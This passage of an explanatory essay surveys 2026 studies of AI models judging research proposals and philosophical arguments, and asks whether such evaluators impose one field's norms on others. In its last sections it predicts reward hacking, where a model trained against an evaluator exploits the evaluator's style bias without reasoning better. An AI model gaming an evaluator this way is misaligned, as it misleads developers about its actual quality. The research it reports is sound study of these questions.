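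Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs with different questions and 60 percent of all 92, so it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Someone flipping a coin would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Answering the question is a sensible standard for a chatbot or an exam, and the models seem to have applied it to work that the experts judged differently. With only 18 pairs, this evidence is tentative but worth following up.

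Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

### Judging machine-learning proposals

A larger test covers machine learning, the field that AI developers know best. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR to proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan for experiments but no results. Twelve models judged whether each plan was sound. Ho and colleagues compared these judgments with the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers with middling scores.

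With ordinary instructions, the models approved nearly everything. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the average across the models.

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

The strict instructions made the models too harsh instead of too lenient, but on average no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve with the standard instructions, rejected every proposal with the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, because the difference between its results for sound and unsound proposals grew from 25 points to 39.

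ICLR's reviewers had seen the results as well as the plan, so some of the models' mistakes may have been unavoidable. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing any results, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8 percent of those the researchers considered unsound. The models can catch gross faults, however. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent.

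SoundnessBench covers only machine learning, so it can't show that an evaluator applies that field's norms elsewhere. But it does provide a baseline for tests in other fields. If models approve three-quarters of the unsound proposals in machine learning, a similar rate in history wouldn't show that they were judging history by machine learning's standards. A researcher would have to show that the models did worse in history or made a different kind of mistake.

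Models can judge proposals poorly and still be good at other parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models design experiments on eight problems in AI development. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. To reach the same score, Claude Opus 5.5's experiments needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert's, although the margin of error was wide. But the models in this test could correct bad ideas after seeing results, which an evaluator reading a proposal can't do.

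In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits the idea that models are better at the parts of research that are easier to check.

### Judging philosophical arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models on what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one. People can still make progress on them by debating arguments. Questions about ethics and free will are typical examples, and some questions in AI safety are similar.

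Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to an ethical theory is any good, even though nobody can mark a model on whether it has the right theory. The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset therefore contains positions and criticisms of them. Experts rated each criticism for qualities such as correctness, clarity, and how central the claim it attacked was to the position, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 1.

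One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what someone believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the objection an overall rating of 0 to 0.05, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Claude's rating is a mistake in philosophy, unrelated to whose writing conventions the critic followed.

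The early results supported the worry about checkable tasks. In tests of models from 2025, reasoning before giving a rating made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. In a newer, small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, however, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked criticisms with about 23 percent less error when it reasoned first.

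In the LMCA dataset, the criticisms written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that an evaluator could do well just by recognizing who wrote each criticism. A developer who trained an evaluator on the dataset might then teach it to reward the prose style of a few philosophers.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines this possibility with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Before training, Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29 percent of the very weak criticisms written by models, but to only 10 percent of the equally weak ones written by people. It may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good argument. However, other AI judges had helped choose the model-written criticisms in the dataset, which probably favored ones that such judges overrate. After training on a few hundred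 expert ratings, Qwen gave none of the weak criticisms a score of 0.9 or higher.

The researchers also had the criticisms reworded. Rewording hardly changed Qwen's ratings, either before or after the training, and the trained model still did better than the original on the new versions. This is the closest thing to a matched-rewrite test in the work on conceptual argument, and the result is reassuring. But a paraphrase probably keeps the order of the argument, the amount of hedging and the kind of evidence, which are what differ between fields. The researchers also didn't ask experts to rate the reworded versions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that particular wording has little effect on this evaluator, but only weak evidence about the effect of writing norms.

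### Will better models adapt?

A model that can recognize a philosophy paper could in principle judge it as a philosopher would. On this view, evaluators impose one field's norms on another because they are weak, and developers need only wait for the problem to disappear as models improve.

Models are getting better at judging philosophical arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with tests of logical consistency and decision theory into a single score out of 100. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and by August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 73.6. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. They expect models to start approaching the limit on LMCA in about a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts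 that limit at a correlation of around 0.85 with the experts' ratings.

Improvement at one kind of judgment doesn't guarantee improvement at another, though. Opus 5 led the index in the same month its near-chance result on TASTE came out. But Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. Recognizing a field may not be enough either, since the older models that Bhatt and colleagues tested could reproduce a research community's vocabulary but followed few of its other norms.

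A higher score on LMCA also means closer agreement with a particular group. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of its 1,461 criticisms. Others rated some of the same criticisms and agreed with her fairly well, but they came from the same small circle of people working on decision theory and AI risk. An evaluator could match their ratings perfectly and still be unfair to a historian or a legal scholar, who might expect a different kind of argument.

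Developers may also use these evaluators to train other models, which is a harder test than rating existing arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests this as a next step and predicts that reward hacking, where the trained model finds ways to get high ratings without reasoning any better, will be a major problem. An evaluator's bias toward a certain style might hardly affect its ratings of ordinary arguments but become important once another model was trained to exploit it.

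LMCA could be adapted to test whether AI evaluators stop imposing one field's norms as models improve. Researchers could rewrite its criticisms to follow the conventions of several fields, keeping the content the same, and compare the ratings of each field's experts with those of older and newer models. If newer models came closer than older ones to matching how much the conventions changed the ratings of each field's experts, it would be reasonable to wait for better models. If they came closer only to the philosophers, developers would also have to collect judgments from the other fields.
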